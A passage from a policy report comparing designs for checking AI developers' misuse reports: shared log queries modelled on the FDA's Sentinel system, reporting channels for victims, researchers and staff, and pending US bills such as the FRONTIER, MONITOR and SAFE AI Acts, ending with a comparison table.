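Developers could also each answer the same question from their own logs without handing the logs over, as American health insurers do with patients' records in the FDA's Sentinel system. An AI version would need a coordinating centre, run by a regulator or an independent institute.

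Suppose the centre wants to know how many accounts used AI models to impersonate the police in March. It writes one definition and one program, and each developer runs the program on its own logs. Two invented developers send back these figures:

| | Active accounts | Accounts that match | Matches per 100,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 10 million | 500 | 5 |
| Developer B | 2 million | 300 | 15 |

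Developer A has more cases, but developer B's rate is three times as high. The companies' threat reports and ban totals would not reveal this. If the centre ran the same program every quarter, it could also track the trend even if a developer changed its classifiers.

The results would still have gaps. Sentinel's records show both the drug and the heart attack, whereas a developer's logs show a scam message but not whether anyone paid. The centre would count only attempts, and only those its program could recognise. It would also miss misuse of downloaded models, and misuse by business customers whose requests the developer doesn't store.

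An insurer gains little by hiding a side effect of another company's drug, but a developer may lose customers if it looks worse than its rivals. It could hide misuse by running the program on only part of its logs. Auditors could test for this with staged accounts, which should appear in the results if the search is complete.

Very small counts could identify people, especially if someone asked for counts of two groups that differed by a single user. The centre would have to withhold small counts, as health agencies often do, and refuse questions that were too narrow. Sharing totals would still be much less intrusive than letting auditors read conversations.

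Competition law is a further obstacle, because rivals that exchange data about their customers could use it to coordinate their business. The Frontier Model Forum designed its threat-sharing agreement with this in mind. Under the agreement, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI may exchange information about weaknesses in models, dangerous capabilities, and threats such as suspected attackers, but may use it only for safety and security. The forum says this has already improved its members' security, but the companies exchange warnings rather than searching their logs together.

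In a system like Sentinel, each developer would send its totals only to the centre. The centre could publish rates but withhold the number of active accounts, which a rival might find valuable. American health insurers also compete with one another, yet they answer the same questions through Sentinel. AI developers would probably still want written assurance from the competition authorities before taking part.

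The forum also worries that sharing information could trigger a legal duty to report it, which would lead companies to share less. Legislators could protect the exchange itself while still requiring a developer that discovers a catastrophe through it to report it. Without that requirement, developers might use a sharing scheme to hide serious incidents.

### Channels for victims, researchers and staff

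The first four designs depend heavily on the developer's own records or reports. A victim, researcher or employee who writes directly to a public office can reveal something the developer never noticed or chose not to disclose. The office would check the report as far as it could, warn other likely victims, and pass leads to auditors or investigators.

Drug regulators have run such channels for decades, but a victim of AI misuse usually can't name the product involved. A useful form would therefore ask for what the victim does have, such as messages, web addresses, payment details and suspicious files. The office could then ask developers to search for the same traces.

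Cybersecurity agencies already warn organisations about weaknesses in their computer systems that attackers could use. Gailmard and colleagues describe a pilot scheme, begun in 2022, in which the US agency CISA sent such warnings to more than 7,600 organisations. If an AI developer gave such an agency its indicators of compromise, the agency could warn victims without publishing the indicators for attackers to read. It could also publicly confirm that it had received and checked them, which nobody has done for the GTG-1002 campaign.

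Outside researchers would bring skills that a small public office may lack. RADAR, a partnership of academics and regulators, has investigated drug reactions since 1998 and found several reactions to cancer drugs and blood thinners that trials had missed. Its work led to changes in drug labels, and Gailmard and colleagues write that it found dangers faster than the FDA did alone. Researchers who test AI models may break the developer's rules, for example by posing as criminals. Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for those who act in good faith and follow agreed methods, but they also want people harmed by careless research to be able to claim compensation.

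Employees need protection most, because they may be the only people who know that managers overruled a warning. Brundage and colleagues suggest protected channels for them and, at the highest assurance level, rewards for revealing hidden computing power or theft. In the aviation scheme, pilots send their reports to NASA, which doesn't license them, so they don't have to admit mistakes to the agency that could ground them. Staff at AI companies could likewise report to a body that doesn't regulate their employer.

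Legal protection will help victims less, because they may not know what to report or how. Drug regulators have never solved this problem. A public channel for reporting AI misuse would also attract mistaken, spiteful and fake reports, some written by AI. The office handling them would have to ask for evidence and look for patterns across many reports.

### What Congress has proposed

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed several of these designs, but none had become law. The mildest is voluntary reporting. *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, from House Science Committee Republicans, describes a programme at NIST, the US standards agency, to collect reports of flaws in AI systems in a national database. The Federation of American Scientists had also proposed a voluntary federal hub for AI incident reports.

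Other bills would make some reports compulsory. The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Republican congressman Nathaniel Moran introduced in June, would require frontier developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) shows that the bill is still in a House committee and has no other sponsor.

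The FRONTIER Act combines compulsory reports with private auditors. Under the July version, as summarised in *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), developers would report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department, which would license "independent verification organisations" to check the largest companies. State attorneys general could ask to receive the reports. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation, so a long delay could be far more expensive under the Act. OpenAI has endorsed compulsory third-party reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

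The bill's definition of catastrophic risk uses much of the same language as the state laws, so it would still exclude most fraud and espionage. An earlier discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), was broader in that an event could count as a critical safety incident without causing actual harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft also contains sections on independent audits and on protecting AI whistleblowers from retaliation.

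Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and there are now two stronger proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on December 3, would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent organisations for checks. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. This would avoid using auditors who depend on the companies for their fees, but most of the act's measures would not start for 18 months.

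The SAFE AI Act would also require incident reports and impose civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). In a September letter, a coalition that includes Consumer Reports and Public Citizen had asked the Senate for mandatory, independent audits (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

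The White House may be the first to require outside checks. Hashim and colleagues report that its AI task force, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. How much the audits help will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see and publish, and on how freely the companies can choose them.

These plans focus on whether models are dangerous. None appears to provide for an independent accident investigator, a shared search of developers' logs, or audits of threat reports. Audits of threat reports would be the easiest to add, because auditors already inside a company could compare a sample of its published cases with its files and read the cases that its reviewers wanted to report but its managers did not.

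### The designs compared

No single design covers all four questions. Auditors cover the most, and level 2 audits can be done with existing technology. But auditors need help from outside the company to find misuse that the company never noticed.

| Design | Are the published cases accurate? | Are serious cases missing? | What do the totals mean? | Did the developer warn the authorities in time? |
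|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government reporting system | A little; officials can ask questions but see only what the developer sends | Partly, for severe events on the compulsory list | Only if developers also disclose how much people use their models | Yes, for events on the list |
| Accredited auditors, level 2 or above | Yes, for the cases they check | Yes among flagged cases; only roughly among the rest | Yes; they can recount the cases and test how much the developer catches | Yes, for the cases they check |
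| Standing investigators | Yes, in great detail, for a few cases | Only if they come across related cases | No | Yes, for the cases they investigate |
| Shared log queries | No | Partly; they can show that a kind of misuse is more common than the reports suggest | Yes, including comparisons between developers | No |
| Channels for victims, researchers and staff | Sometimes, if the person has evidence | Yes for some cases, including ones the developer never noticed | No, because people choose whether to report | Sometimes, if staff reveal a delay |
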